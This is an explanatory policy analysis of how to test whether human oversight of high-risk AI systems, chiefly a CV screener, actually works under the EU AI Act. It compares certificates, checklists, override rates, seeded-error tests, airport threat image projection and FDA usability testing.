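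The heading on overload is also promising, but the deployer sets the workload. A standard for providers could require the software company to work out how many rejections a recruiter can review in an hour and state the figure in the instructions. Article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions, so the figure could then bind the employer. Finding out whether the draft does this requires the full text, which DIN sells from €105.20.

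The draft of EN 18286 dates from October 2025, and the Commission's citation of the standard took effect about a year later. If the oversight standard takes as long from the start of the German comment period, it will be cited in August 2027, less than four months before the oversight duty applies to listed uses such as hiring. Providers will have to design many of their systems before they know the final text.

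CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure to speed up standards work. CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote on a standard if the earlier round of consultation goes well, and then deal with the comments in the next version. If they treat the oversight draft this way, an objection that the clause on testing is too weak might not change anything until the second edition. Companies that followed the first edition could meanwhile benefit from the presumption of conformity.

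According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that the acceleration could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Supporters replied that it balances urgency with transparency because the public consultation remains. In November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raised with the Commission how the standards organisations do this work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her concern matters because the standard could settle in practice what counts as enough oversight, which lawmakers left open.

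### Certificates and audits for sale

A vendor can already show customers a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. To get one, an organisation pays a certification body to audit its policies, responsibilities and procedures for managing AI. The certificate shows that this management system meets the standard, but not that people can effectively oversee a particular product.

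An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not even establish compliance with the AI Act's rule on quality management. The European Commission says that the standard's goals and definitions are not aligned with that rule, which is why it requested EN 18286 as a separate standard. A certified provider preparing for the Act can probably still reuse some of its procedures, because an annex in the draft of EN 18286 shows how that standard's sections correspond to those of ISO/IEC 42001.

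Buyers should also check whose management system the certificate covers, because the software company's certificate does not cover the employer's. If the employer obtains its own certificate, an auditor may look at how the employer assigns and trains reviewers, which is closer to the duty in Article 26. But such an audit normally checks that suitable procedures exist and that staff follow them. An auditor could confirm that a recruiter had attended the course and signed off every batch of rejections, without finding out how many of the 400 errors the recruiter caught.

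Another international document, ISO/IEC 42105, deals directly with human oversight. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) page lists it as draft guidance, with a German comment period that ended in February 2026. Such guidance consists of recommendations, so an organisation can't meaningfully claim to have passed it. Neither of these international documents creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

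An independent audit of a hiring tool can also leave oversight unexamined. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit, which compares the tool's results for people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The audit provides valuable information that a management system certificate doesn't. But a CV screener could do well in it even if the recruiter accepted all its rejections without reading the CVs. The audit could also miss a bias against applicants with career breaks, unless that bias produced a visible difference between the results for women and men.

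Auditors can assess the software company's procedures, the screener's results or the recruiter's performance, and a good result for one is weak evidence about the others. An employer that buys an audit should therefore ask which of these the auditor will examine.

### What checklists ask for

While the standards are unfinished, providers can use checklists to prepare their files. Spain's AESIA (2025) includes one in its non-binding guide to Article 14. It lists 32 documents that a provider or deployer could prepare:

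| Subject | Provider | Deployer | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and development | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| Interface for monitoring the system | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Governance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| "Forced error" mode | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Level of autonomy and stopping the system | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 11 | 1 | 32 |

The first two rows account for three quarters of the list. Those documents mostly describe how the system meets the Act's other requirements, such as those on data, logging and cybersecurity, and how a user can monitor this. They could help a reviewer understand the system, but a company could prepare all 24 without considering what the reviewer does when the system is wrong.

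The most useful idea is the forced error mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people notice. AESIA's example is an insulin pump that proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to spot the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. The provider supplies this mode, and the deployer uses it to test and train staff before the system goes live. AESIA restricts it to test environments because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real mistake. Reviewers who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual, so a good result in this mode is less informative than a bad one.

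The guide tells deployers to analyse how people respond to the planted errors, but the only document it lists under this heading is a manual describing the feature. A company could complete the checklist even if nobody had ever switched the feature on, or if its reviewers had missed every planted error.

AESIA also usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many actions. None of the 32 entries specifically addresses how many cases each reviewer handles or how much time they have. The guide is better on training, which it says should include evaluating whether people have absorbed the material.

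The toolkit by Punzi and colleagues is much more detailed and is specific to recruitment systems built on another company's language model. It divides Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items. Its 488 questions are meant to help a provider's developers and compliance staff collect evidence that the system satisfies every item.

One sample question on Article 14 is what information and tools help overseers interpret the system's outputs properly. As evidence, Punzi and colleagues suggest the output of techniques that explain the system's results. This would show that an explanation exists, but not that recruiters can use it.

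The same problem affects other entries in both checklists:

| What the checklist asks for | An answer that would fit | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A procedure for the chosen level of autonomy (AESIA) | "A recruiter approves every rejection" | The recruiter has seconds for each CV |
| A manual for stopping the system (AESIA) | Instructions for a stop button | Nobody has said when to use it |
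| A manual for the forced error mode (AESIA) | A description of the feature | Nobody has tested the reviewers |
| Tools for interpreting outputs (Punzi and colleagues) | A list of factors behind each score | Recruiters can't tell when the list is wrong |

A longer checklist could ask about these things too, but Langer and colleagues point out that the list has no natural end, because one could always add more detailed requirements about reviewers' skills or the maximum length of an oversight shift. They also note that it is unclear how often an organisation should repeat the assessment, and whether evidence of a problem should trigger a new one. They accept that checklists would be a straightforward way to check compliance but doubt that they would reduce risk as much as the Act intends.

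Checklists are still useful for the faults they can catch. A screening tool that gives the recruiter no way to reverse a rejection fails Article 14 however skilled the recruiter is, and a developer can discover this in minutes by answering a checklist question. Running an experiment on a system without a working override button would waste time.

### Evidence the provider may not have

Even a conscientious provider may struggle to answer some of the questions if its screener relies on another company's language model. The provider remains responsible for the conformity assessment, but the model's developer may keep the code, training data and much of the test evidence secret. Punzi and colleagues explain that the Act entitles the provider to only part of the technical documentation that the developer must make available to authorities. They warn that these gaps can also make meaningful oversight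 harder for the employer.

For example, the software company may not know why the model gives low scores to CVs written in a certain style, so it can't explain this to recruiters. It can test the screener on sample CVs and describe the errors it finds. But if the developer then updates the model, the screener may make errors that recruiters haven't learned to look for, and the technical file will be out of date.

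The amended Act requires the software provider and the model developer to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully. The provider can cite this requirement in negotiations, but Punzi and colleagues note that developers of large models have more bargaining power than the companies that build on them. A small provider may have to accept whatever a large developer offers, or choose a more open model.

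The amendment also helps some deployers that turn a general-purpose system into a high-risk one and so become providers. The original provider must give them enough documentation to assess compliance, tell them about known limitations and ways the system fails, and grant technical access for testing. But it doesn't have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that used a chatbot to rank applicants despite such a restriction would have to assess its own oversight arrangements with whatever it could learn by testing the chatbot from outside.

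## Measuring whether oversight works

Certificates and checklists don't measure how many wrong rejections the recruiter catches once the screener is in use. Langer and colleagues contrast checklists, which take few resources but can pass an arrangement that doesn't work, with experiments, which take many more. In the experiments, reviewers oversee the system for a set period while researchers record whether the reviewers detect wrong outputs, step in when necessary and override correct ones by mistake.

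The results of an experiment in one workplace may not carry over to another. For example, someone who oversees autonomous vehicles has to stay alert for hours, while a recruiter may need training in ethical reasoning. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist and running an experiment where its results are unclear. That would save money, but it could miss nominal review, because every box on a checklist can be ticked even when the review is only nominal.

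They also warn that, in hindsight, a company can defend almost any arrangement as the best one possible. An employer can guard against this by writing down before a test what result would count as failure.

What to test depends on what the employer expects from oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims: taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and getting better results than either the person or the system would alone. An employer could test the first by switching the screener off for a day and seeing whether its recruiters can still cope. The other two need measures of how well people review:

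| Measure | What it needs | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | A log of decisions | Reversing a quota of cases at random |
| Time per case | Time stamps | Leaving the CV open while doing something else |
| Hit and false alarm rates, using seeded errors | Realistic wrong outputs, plus correct ones for comparison | Planting easy errors, or warning reviewers |
| Re-review of a random sample | Independent experts who haven't seen the reviewer's decision | Choosing lenient experts or easy vacancies |
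| Outcomes with and without the reviewer | Right answers, and a record of what the system alone would have done | Choosing a flattering comparison |

Override rates and review times are very easy to collect, but review times mainly help expose reviews that were too quick to be real. Any of these measures can also change how reviewers work once managers make it a target. Productivity targets reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, as Gaube and colleagues note, and a target for overrides would reward them for rejecting outputs quickly.

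### Why the override rate misleads

Suppose two recruiters each review the screener's 8,000 rejections and reverse 620 of them. One has the 60% hit rate and 5% false alarm rate from earlier examples. The other picks 620 cases at random.

| Recruiter | Override rate | Wrong rejections caught | Correct rejections reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 7.75% | 240 of 400 | 380 of 7,600 |
| Random | 7.75% | 31 of 400 | 589 of 7,600 |

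A dashboard that displays only the override rate would show no difference between the two recruiters. The employer could tell them apart by having an expert recheck 50 of each recruiter's overrides, which takes about four hours per recruiter. Around 19 of the skilled recruiter's 50 would be right, but only two or three of the other's. This check doesn't reveal how many errors either recruiter missed.

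In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos with help from an AI system that had also judged them, and some of the AI's outputs contained planted errors. The experts recognised 44% of these errors and wrongly disagreed with 10% of the correct outputs, so they had some ability to tell the two apart (a d′ of about 1.1). But they revised their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17% of the time) as when it was wrong (21%). An expert who disbelieved the AI could sensibly leave their own rating alone, so the number of revisions is almost useless for measuring whether the experts had noticed a problem.

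### Testing with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known wrong output placed among real cases to test whether reviewers catch it. For the CV screener, it might be a recommendation to reject a fictional applicant, a qualified nurse, for having no licence when the licence is on page two of her CV. If the recruiter overrides the recommendation, that counts as a hit.

Suppose the employer seeds 60 errors and the recruiter catches 48, a hit rate of 80%. Because 60 cases are only a sample, the recruiter's true hit rate could be higher or lower. A 95% interval gives a range of plausible values, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of such tests:

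| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval for the hit rate | Reviewer's time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 60 | 48 | 68% to 88% | 5 hours |
| 240 | 192 | 74% to 85% | 20 hours |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases. A test with 60 errors is enough to expose very poor oversight, since a recruiter who caught only 12 would have an interval of about 12% to 32%. But a test this size can't reliably rank two decent recruiters. If one catches 48 and the other 42, the difference could easily be due to chance.

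The five hours cover only half the test, because the employer also has to measure false alarms. It could have an expert confirm 200 correct rejections from the recruiter's ordinary work, which would take about 17 hours. If the recruiter had reversed 10 of them, the false alarm rate would be 5%, with an interval of about 3% to 9%. Someone also has to write the seeded applications, which may take longer than reviewing them.

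The reason a recruiter fails to correct an error can indicate what to fix. Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring into having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. If the interface never displayed page two of the nurse's CV, the provider should fix the interface. If the recruiter skipped the page, they may have had too little time. If they read it but didn't recognise the licence, they need training. A recruiter who recognised the mistake but let the rejection stand may lack the authority to reverse it. It is therefore worth asking reviewers what they noticed as well as recording what they did.

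A good score applies only to the cases that reach the reviewer. Under the selective review described earlier, the recruiter sees 2,400 rejections, which contain 200 of the screener's 400 errors. With a hit rate of 80%, the recruiter catches 160 errors, or 40% of the total. An employer that reported only the 80% would be misleading people about how many of the screener's errors are caught.

Hit rates also matter for deciding whether a review scheme is worth paying for. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a scheme in which AI flags possible errors in US food aid payments and staff check them. The simulation assumes that staff correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags. If staff rely on the flags alone, 17 jurisdictions reach the study's target at a correction rate of 60%, and 21 reach it at 100%. If staff also carry out ordinary reviews, 24 reach it at 60%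 and 27 at 100%. An agency could test its own staff before buying the system and use their measured rate instead of the assumed one.

### Rechecking finished decisions

Seeded errors test only for mistakes that somebody thought to plant. To find others, independent experts can recheck a random sample of decisions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes something similar for companies that use AI in their own research. For each AI-generated output in the sample, the company would record the kind of human review, how much AI had helped with that review, and any defects found later. It would then report how common and how serious the defects were, and how long they took to find.

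A rise in missed errors can mean that reviewers are catching fewer of the AI's mistakes or that the AI is making more of them. If experts find twice as many missed errors as last year, the employer should check whether the AI screener has changed before blaming the recruiter.

Rechecking is much less efficient than seeding when errors are rare. The skilled recruiter accepts 7,380 rejections, of which 160 (about 2%) are wrong. An expert who rechecks a random 400 of the accepted rejections will spend 33 hours and find about nine errors. The employer can then conclude only that the recruiter missed between about 90 and 310 errors in the year. Even if the employer knew that exactly 240 reversals were right, the recruiter's hit rate could plausibly be anything from 44% to 73%, a wider range than five hours of seeded cases gave.

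The expert's own mistakes are a bigger problem. If the expert wrongly objects to 5% of correct rejections, the sample will produce about 20 false objections on top of the nine real errors, and the recruiter will look about three times as careless as they are. The employer can reduce the number of false objections by having a second expert independently judge each case that the first one objects to. Neither expert should see the recruiter's decision before judging the case.

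Still, rechecking has two advantages over seeding. It can uncover a kind of error nobody expected, and each error it finds was made in a real applicant's case, which the employer may be able to reopen.

### Comparing results with and without the reviewer

The most direct test of oversight is whether people are better off because of it. The employer can run this test without switching off human review if the software stores each recommendation before the recruiter acts on it. The stored recommendations are what the screener would have decided alone, so the employer can compare them and the recruiter's decisions with experts' judgements on a sample of cases.

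The screener alone wrongly rejects 400 people. The random recruiter corrects 31 of those rejections but makes 589 unnecessary reversals, or 19 for each applicant helped. With the 369 wrong rejections that remain, that makes 958 errors in total. The skilled recruiter corrects 240 wrong rejections, with fewer than two unnecessary reversals for each. The employer should decide how much worse a wrong rejection is than a wasted interview before it sees the results, because choosing afterward could make almost any reviewer look worthwhile.

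To find out whether recruiters using the screener also do better than recruiters working alone, the employer needs recruiters to judge a random sample of CVs without seeing the screener's recommendations. Otherwise, the employer could show that its recruiters improve on a poor screener without revealing that they did better before it bought the software.

### False threats in airport X-rays

Airport security has the closest working precedent for seeded errors. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes how security officers look at an X-ray image of a bag and decide within seconds whether it is harmless. If they suspect a prohibited item, colleagues typically search the bag by hand and test it for traces of explosives. Real threats are so rare that, without seeded ones, officers would get little practice and almost no feedback.

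Threat image projection inserts false threats into this work without warning the officer. The software either superimposes a stored X-ray image of a threat, such as a gun, on the image of a passenger's real bag, or displays a complete image of a bag with a threat inside. Whether the officer responds to the false threat or misses it, a message then reveals that it was a test. Officers who raise an alarm when nothing was projected see a message that this was not a test.

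The EU's detailed aviation security rules, which EUR-Lex publishes in their original 2015 version, set several conditions for these systems:

- The system must be able to store each officer's results for at least 12 months.
- Where it uses complete images, the library must be large enough that an officer is unlikely to see the same one twice within 12 months.
- National authorities must regularly check that projections are realistic and relevant, and that the image libraries are up to date.
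- Software that clears simple bags without human review must not clear images that contain a projected threat.

Airports can also use projection for officers' regular training, instead of at least six hours of classroom or computer training every six months. The library must then contain at least 6,000 images of at least 1,500 different threat articles, and the officer must spend at least a third of their working hours on the equipment. Officers must requalify at least every three years, with a standard image test and an evaluation of their performance at work. Later amendments, such as the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026), may have changed some details of the 2015 rules.

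The condition on automatic clearing would matter for AI oversight too. If the CV screener sends only doubtful cases to the recruiter, the software has to make sure that the seeded errors are among those cases. The test then measures whether the recruiter catches errors, but it doesn't detect errors that the screener never passes on.

Airport security officers catch most of the fake threats projected into X-ray images of baggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport, and rates of about 80% to 90% in earlier studies. At many airports, officers who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass an image test before they can resume screening.

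But not all the projected threats look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 projected images from the same airport. The officers judged that 24% contained visual flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed unrealistic scenarios, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. At least one of these faults appeared in 34% of the images, and they were much more common for loose items in a tray (65%) than for bags (8%).

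Officers might therefore learn to spot flaws in the projection instead of weapons, but the effect on the hit rate is probably limited. Even if officers had caught every unrealistic image, they would still have needed to catch about 82% of the others to reach 88% overall. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that projection still serves its purpose but needs fewer flaws.

A good testing tool also needs good administration, as American experience shows. According to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, managers must check officers' projection results every month and send officers who score below a secret target for retraining. But GAO found that some airports did not report results between 2009 and 2014, which limited the security agency's ability to use the data to improve training. The agency issued new procedures in October 2016.

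The agency also hires role players to carry prohibited items through checkpoints, in roughly 6,500 tests a year at the time of the report. These tests assess more than X-ray reading, including whether staff follow the right procedures. However, the agency judged the pass rates from one such programme to be unreliable. An employer could run a similar test by sending a fictional application through its whole hiring process. This would show whether an applicant whose rejection is reversed then gets proper consideration or is overlooked by the hiring manager.

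A software company could build much of this for hiring, including the tools that insert cases, show messages and keep records. It would find the test cases harder to supply. The Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* page lists a set of images approved for use on screening equipment across the UK. Airports can share these images because a bomb is a threat at every airport. Whether a rejection is wrong depends on the vacancy and the employer's criteria, so employers would have to write or adapt many of their own cases.

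### When there is no agreed right answer

If an officer suspects a bag, someone can open it to see whether the officer was right. An employer has no equivalent way to check whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well, and a lender can't check whether someone it refused would have repaid. Fairness is even harder to check because, as Langer and colleagues point out, it has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once.

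One solution is to seed only errors of fact, such as an overlooked licence. Another is to have three experienced recruiters judge each test CV independently and keep only the cases on which they agree. Both methods produce defensible answers but leave out the difficult cases. A recruiter who catches 80% of clear errors may do much worse when a decision depends on judgement.

An employer with many recruiters can measure how much an AI screener influences them, even when the right decision is disputed. It can show them all the same borderline CV, telling half that the screener recommends an interview and the other half that it recommends rejection. If 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would interview the applicant, the recommendation is strongly influencing them. The test doesn't show whether they are wrong to follow it.

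Seeding single cases also can't test whether anyone would notice a pattern, such as a bias against applicants with career breaks. To test that, the employer could plant the bias in a copy of a month's results and see whether whoever monitors the screener's overall behaviour notices it.

### Realistic cases and natural behaviour

Recruiters may learn to recognise seeded applications, as airport officers recognise some projected images. CVs by the same writer may share a style, and a careful recruiter who phones a fictional applicant will quickly discover the test. Real mistakes from previous years, with the personal details changed, should look more natural. But somebody already found these mistakes, so they may be easier than average to catch, and the hit rate could be too high.

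The main weakness of AESIA's forced error mode is that reviewers are likely to know they are being tested. Hiding seeded errors in ordinary work avoids this. The employer can tell recruiters that some cases contain seeded errors without saying which.

Even hidden test errors can change how carefully recruiters check. If only 40 of an improved screener's 8,000 rejections are wrong, seeding 60 more errors raises the error rate from 0.5% to 1.2%. Recruiters who find errors more often will probably look harder for them. This helps if the employer seeds errors all year, which is one reason airports do it. If the employer seeds them only during an audit, the result will probably be better than the recruiters' usual performance.

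A small employer that seeds five errors a month all year will have seeded 60, but if a heavier workload halves the recruiter's hit rate in March, the employer may need several months to tell the decline from bad luck. Langer and colleagues mention system updates and staff changes as possible reasons to test again, and a sudden increase in workload seems an equally good one.

### Effects on real applicants

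An employer could seed errors by changing the screener's recommendations for real applicants, but an applicant could then lose a job if the recruiter missed the error. Using fictional applicants avoids this risk. Airports can likewise test officers during normal work because nobody is harmed if an officer misses a fictional gun. The software should identify the applicant as fictional as soon as the recruiter has decided, before a hiring manager spends time on the application.

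Reviewing fictional applicants takes time that the recruiter could spend on real ones. In the five hours it takes to review 60 seeded cases, the recruiter could carefully check 60 more real rejections. About three of those would be errors, and the recruiter would probably catch two. Leaving those two uncorrected is a small loss compared with the benefit of learning whether the recruiter catches 80% of wrong rejections or 20%.

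The employer should also decide in advance what it will do for applicants if the result is bad. A recruiter who catches only 20% of seeded errors has probably let about 320 of the year's 400 wrong rejections stand. Retraining the recruiter may help future applicants, but to help those 320, the employer would have to recheck past rejections while it can still offer some of them an interview.

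## What regulators could require as evidence

An employer that seeds errors or rechecks its recruiter's decisions can find out how well its oversight works, but no rule clearly obliges it to do either. What employers and software companies measure will depend largely on what regulators accept as proof. Regulators could ask for six kinds of evidence, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

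| Evidence | Who pays | What it would reveal about the CV screener | Can software produce it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Provider, very little | Who answers for the screener | Yes, apart from the signature |
| Documents | Provider and deployer, in staff time | The planned oversight, including roles, training and controls | It can draft them but can't check that they are true |
| Logs | Provider builds them in, deployer stores them | How long the recruiter took and which rejections they reversed | Yes |
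| User testing before sale | Provider | Whether typical recruiters can catch the screener's errors | No |
| Repeated tests at the deployer | Deployer | Whether this recruiter catches errors with this workload | No, but it can insert cases and score the answers |
| Independent audit of outcomes | Deployer, or the authority | How many applicants remain wrongly rejected, including through errors nobody thought to seed | No |

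The order depends partly on what a regulator wants to establish, because a log is often enough to expose careless review.

An employer could make the same declaration of oversight whether the recruiter caught 300 of the 400 wrong rejections or none. Documents add detail, but their value as evidence depends largely on the questions the regulator asks. Punzi and colleagues suggest asking who is responsible for oversight and whether overseers have adequate training to recognise the system's risks, but an employer can answer both in a sentence. A regulator would learn more by asking how many rejections each recruiter reviews and how many hours they have to do it. The employer could find these figures in an afternoon, and they would reveal an allowance of 20 seconds per CV.

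Technical inspections have similar limits. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's requirements to methods of verification. For oversight, these include confirming that an operator can take control at any time, confirming that the system records its actions, and assessing whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary. An inspector could make that last assessment by looking at the screen or by running an experiment with recruiters, and would learn very different things from each.

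Logs may satisfy part of the AI Act's recording duty and still be poor evidence of oversight, according to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026). An investigator checking whether the recruiter could have reversed a rejection has to connect the recruiter's click with their permissions and the time the email went out. This might not be possible if these are in three separate logs with no common case number. Spain's AESIA recommends recording both the action the system proposed and the one the person finally took. An auditor would need both to compare results with and without the recruiter. In *Article 14 at runtime*, Sirkkavaara distinguishes the evidence a tool produces from the judgment on compliance, which people still have to make.

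### Powers the AI Act already gives

Article 9, on risk management, is the strongest existing basis for demanding user tests. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must test a high-risk system before sale to ensure it meets the Act's requirements for such systems, including Article 14. They must choose the metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance. For example, the software company might decide that recruiters must catch at least 60% of wrong rejections while reversing no more than 5% of correct ones.

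An authority could therefore ask the company which threshold it set for oversight and whether the screener met it. But Article 9 doesn't expressly require tests with people, so the company could set and meet a target that the override button works in 99.9% of attempts. The authority would have grounds to object because, according to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the technical file must explain why the performance metrics suit the particular system and assess the oversight measures it needs.

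Providers must also consider the training they can expect deployers' staff to have and the likely context of use. If most employers allow 90 seconds per CV, a provider would struggle to defend a test that gave recruiters an hour for each. Still, Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so it would be difficult to hold the provider responsible if an employer later halved its recruiter's hours.

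Monitoring after sale could fill some of this gap. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers must collect and analyse data that let them evaluate whether their systems still comply with the rules, including Article 14. Deployers may supply the data, but the article doesn't require an employer to run the test that would produce a hit rate. It also exempts sensitive operational data held by law enforcement authorities.

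Lawmakers have weakened one tool for making this monitoring specific. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026, according to *Chapter IX* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The amended version requires only guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk rules apply to hiring. The Commission could still use the template to ask for missed errors as well as override rates.

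The fundamental rights impact assessment that Article 27 requires of some deployers could also include more than a description of planned oversight. For example, a welfare office could be required to report its officials' test results and caseloads in the planned questionnaire. Extending the assessment to most private employers would require new legislation.

The consultant Brinsa (2026) explains in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* that national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can also investigate by obtaining documents, datasets and, under certain conditions, source code. Anyone with grounds to believe that a company has breached the Act can complain to them. But Brinsa notes that the Commission's September list still showed several member states with no designated authority. Source code would also help little here, because it doesn't show how carefully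 a recruiter reads.

Responsibility may also be split between regulators. In the July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council made the EU's AI Office the supervisor of many systems whose provider also developed the underlying AI model, or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. Deployers outside that group remain under national supervision. If a large model developer sold the CV screener, the AI Office might hold the provider's user tests while a national authority investigated the employer's staffing. The two would have to share information to find out why the recruiter was missing errors.

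The next table gives one reading of what is missing:

| Evidence | Existing basis | What is missing | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs that connect each output with the reviewer's decision | Article 12 | Minimum contents for systems such as CV screeners | A standard |
| User tests before sale | Article 9 and Annex IV | A clear statement that testing oversight requires real reviewers | A standard or guidance |
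| Caseloads and review times | Article 26 | A list of the figures deployers should keep | Guidance |
| Repeated tests at the deployer | Articles 26 and 72, indirectly | An explicit duty to run them | New law, or contracts |
| Regular independent audits of outcomes | Authorities' power to investigate | A duty to commission them | New law |

The draft standard on human oversight has a heading on testing for automation bias, so it may settle the second row, but a standard for providers could not require every employer to test its own recruiters.

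### The FDA's tests with device users

The best-developed precedent for user testing comes from medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects manufacturers to study whether a device works and also how people use it, which is called human factors engineering. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) defines a "use error" as an action or omission that differs from what the manufacturer expected, produces a result the user didn't expect, could cause harm, and isn't due solely to a failure of the device.

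A doctor who accepts an AI system's wrong diagnosis arguably fits this definition, because the doctor's check failed as well as the device. The manufacturer expected the doctor to check the diagnosis, and the doctor expected the right treatment to follow.

The FDA's procedure has roughly five steps:

1. The manufacturer describes the device's users, where they will use it, and the critical tasks, which are those that could cause serious harm if someone performs them wrongly or not at all.
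2. It watches people use early versions and interviews them to find problems it had not foreseen.
3. It changes the design to remove or reduce the risks.
4. It tests the final design with representative users, normally in simulated use. The testers observe what participants do, check what they know and interview them afterwards.
5. It analyses the errors that remain and the risk they pose.

The FDA insists on simulation because manufacturers cannot anticipate many use errors until they watch people use the device. It also considers the probability of use errors very hard to determine, so it gives more weight to how severe the harm could be.

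For the CV screener, the critical task would be recognising a wrong rejection. The software company would watch recruiters work through realistic applications, find out why they missed errors, change the interface and test again with new recruiters. It should not use its own staff for the final test. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, advises device makers to exclude employees and prominent experts because neither group is typical of users.

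These tests often use about 15 people from each group of users, which is enough to discover common problems. If 20% of recruiters would overlook the second page of a CV, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of 15 participants will do so. If only 5% would, the chance falls to 54%. Fifteen people are much less useful for estimating how common a problem is. If 12 of them find the second page, the true share of recruiters who would find it could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 93%.

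Measuring a hit rate takes more cases from each person. If 15 recruiters each review 20 wrong rejections and 80 correct ones, at five minutes per case, the test takes 125 hours and costs $4,500 at the illustrative $36 an hour used earlier. If the recruiters' individual hit rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average hit rate will be accurate to within about eight points either way. That is accurate enough to distinguish a screener whose errors people catch 60% of the time from one whose errors they catch 30% of the time.

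The FDA doesn't require a full test for every device. In May 2026 it issued guidance with a "risk-based framework" for the human factors information that manufacturers should submit (FDA, 2026). A flowchart in the guidance helps determine when a brief rationale may be enough and when the FDA expects detailed evidence from tests, according to the engineering consultancy Exponent (2026). The regulatory expert Lenz writes that for years it was not always clear which devices needed testing, especially under the 510(k) procedure, which covers devices similar to ones already on sale (*FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Submissions*, 2026).

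The FDA also revised its main human factors guidance for medical devices in August 2026, for the first time in ten years. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the revision did not fundamentally change what the agency expects from validation tests. An EU standard could therefore borrow from a method that has been stable for a decade.

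The test would also share the method's limits. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can propose another approach. A simulated session lasts hours, so it could miss over-reliance that builds up over months of mostly correct outputs. The test would be a large improvement on a list of features, but like any assessment before sale, it can't cover the workload a deployer later sets.

### What the Dutch and UK authorities ask for

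Data protection authorities already have to judge human involvement under the GDPR. The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted on the question in March and April 2025. Its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) draws on court decisions, research and staff experience, and refers to Article 14 of the AI Act.

The final guidance followed in July 2025. A summary of the consultation, Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention*, lists its four chapters. For the employer in the hiring example, they might translate into the following evidence:

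- Human factors: what the recruiter knows about the job and the screener, and how much time they have.
- Technology and design: what the recruiter sees on the screen, and whether reversing a rejection is as easy as accepting it.
- Process: when the recruiter steps in, and what happens after a reversal.
- Governance: who is responsible for oversight, and how the employer checks that it works.

Under the final version, the person assessing a case must consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. An organisation can document this by recording, for example, what the recruiter learned from phoning an applicant or reading a covering letter that the screener ignored. Similar evidence helped Uber in the case of the driver it had interviewed.

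Guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office in 2020 and from Europe's data protection authorities suggests treating decisions as solely automated if human reviewers agree with the system too often, as Green reports in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). This gives organisations a reason to record how often their reviewers disagree with the system. The guidance predates the UK's 2025 legislation on meaningful involvement.

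How often reviewers agree with an AI system is weak evidence of whether they are effective, because even a perfect reviewer would rarely disagree with an accurate system. Green also objects that people often override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse, so requiring overrides can create a false appearance of quality control. A regulator could use high agreement rates to decide where to test reviewers, then use the test results to judge whether they are effective.

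### Proof before adoption

Green would require government agencies to prove that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. He thinks the default assumption should be that it doesn't.

Green would have the agency first write a report justifying the algorithm. The agency would rule out unacceptable uses, then consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It should rely mainly on the algorithm when the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people should decide by default and use the algorithm only as far as rigorous research shows that it helps.

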